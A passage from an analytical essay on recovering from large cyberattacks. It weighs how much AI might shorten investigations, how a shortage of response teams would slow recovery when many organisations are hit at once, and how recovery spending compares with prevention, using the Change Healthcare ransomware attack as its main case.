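Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much AI shortens a real recovery, so the table is the best guide. AI should help most with investigation, where people read huge numbers of log entries to trace an intruder. It could also write the configuration for new servers and help engineers understand 40-year-old programs before they replace them. At Change, it might have sped up the review of stolen files. In May 2024, Witty expected the company to spend several more months on that review before it could identify the people affected.

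Faster investigation shortens only part of a recovery. Suppose a recovery takes 35 days, one step after another, and investigation takes ten of them. If AI made investigators five times faster, the recovery would still take 27 days. The gain would be larger if other steps could start earlier, but employees would still have to queue for their passwords and customers would still have to decide whether to reconnect. Managers would also have to trust an AI's finding that a server is clean. Signing off a compromised server can force the company to start its recovery again, so most investigators will probably check the important findings themselves.

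### Seven firms for one victim

By the afternoon of the attack, experts from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon and other companies were travelling to Change's command centre in Nashville, where they joined teams from the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks. UnitedHealth brought in at least seven outside firms. UnitedHealth is one of the largest companies in the world, the attack hit one of its subsidiaries, and the outside firms were evidently available that week.

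The Cyber Monitoring Centre points out that JLR was also a single victim, and that the other losses spread through its trading links. WannaCry and the CrowdStrike outage hit many organisations at once. AI makes it easier for attackers to do the same, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Suppose a country has 100 teams able to lead a full recovery, and each needs three weeks per victim. If the 12 organisations whose networks the PaperCut attacker fully controlled all ask for help, they get it immediately. If all 395 victims that GreyNoise identified need a full recovery, they have to queue for teams, as flaws do in Faghani's repair queue. The teams work in four rounds, and the last group waits nine weeks for its recovery to start.

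Smaller organizations would wait longer for help. Large companies often pay response firms a retainer for priority, while a small hospital or water utility may not look for a firm until the day of the attack. Federal relief after the Change Healthcare attack was also uneven, and the hospitals that missed out were disproportionately rural and independent.

AI could increase the supply of expert help by letting each response team handle more victims, or by giving a small town's only technician some of an expert's knowledge. Until there is evidence of that, an organisation that expects an attack that hits many organisations at once should plan to manage the first week without outside help. It needs printed contact lists, a copy of its data that no network account can delete, and staff who have practised restoring from that copy. The Office of Financial Research found that Change had no such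 well-rehearsed plan.

### How safe an investment recovery is

The case for spending on recovery first is that it is useful whatever goes wrong. A patch fixes one flaw, and execution control stops some kinds of attack, but a tested backup helps after a zero-day, a stolen password or a faulty update. On the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figures, shortening JLR's shutdown by one week would have saved £108 million at its British plants, not counting suppliers.

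This argument leaves out data theft, which recovery cannot undo. Change had to tell the US health department that the attack affected 192.7 million people, nearly two thirds of the population, a figure it reached only in July 2025 (Nixon Peabody (2025)). A perfect backup would not have protected any of them. The ransom didn't protect them either, since Witty could not assure Congress that the criminals had kept no copies (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*). Attackers who steal data before encrypting it still have something to sell even if the victim recovers in a day.

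Physical harm can also be permanent. The study that Paubox summarises links ransomware attacks to higher death rates among hospital patients. Attacks can affect patients at nearby hospitals too. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month. The two departments' own computers were working, but they received more ambulances, patients waited longer, and more people left without seeing a doctor. For industrial equipment, restoring the data may be the smaller part of recovery. If attackers wreck the machinery, as they did at the Israeli food processor, the owner has to wait for repairs or new parts, which better software does not speed up.

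Prevention was also much cheaper at Change, the case with the clearest record. A second login check on one portal would probably have blocked the attackers' route in. UnitedHealth's policy already required that check on every system outsiders could reach, but nobody had noticed that this portal lacked it. Recovery spending can limit the damage from such oversights, and a backup the attackers could not reach would have helped Change most. It would have shortened the outage by some weeks, but it would not have prevented the theft of records.
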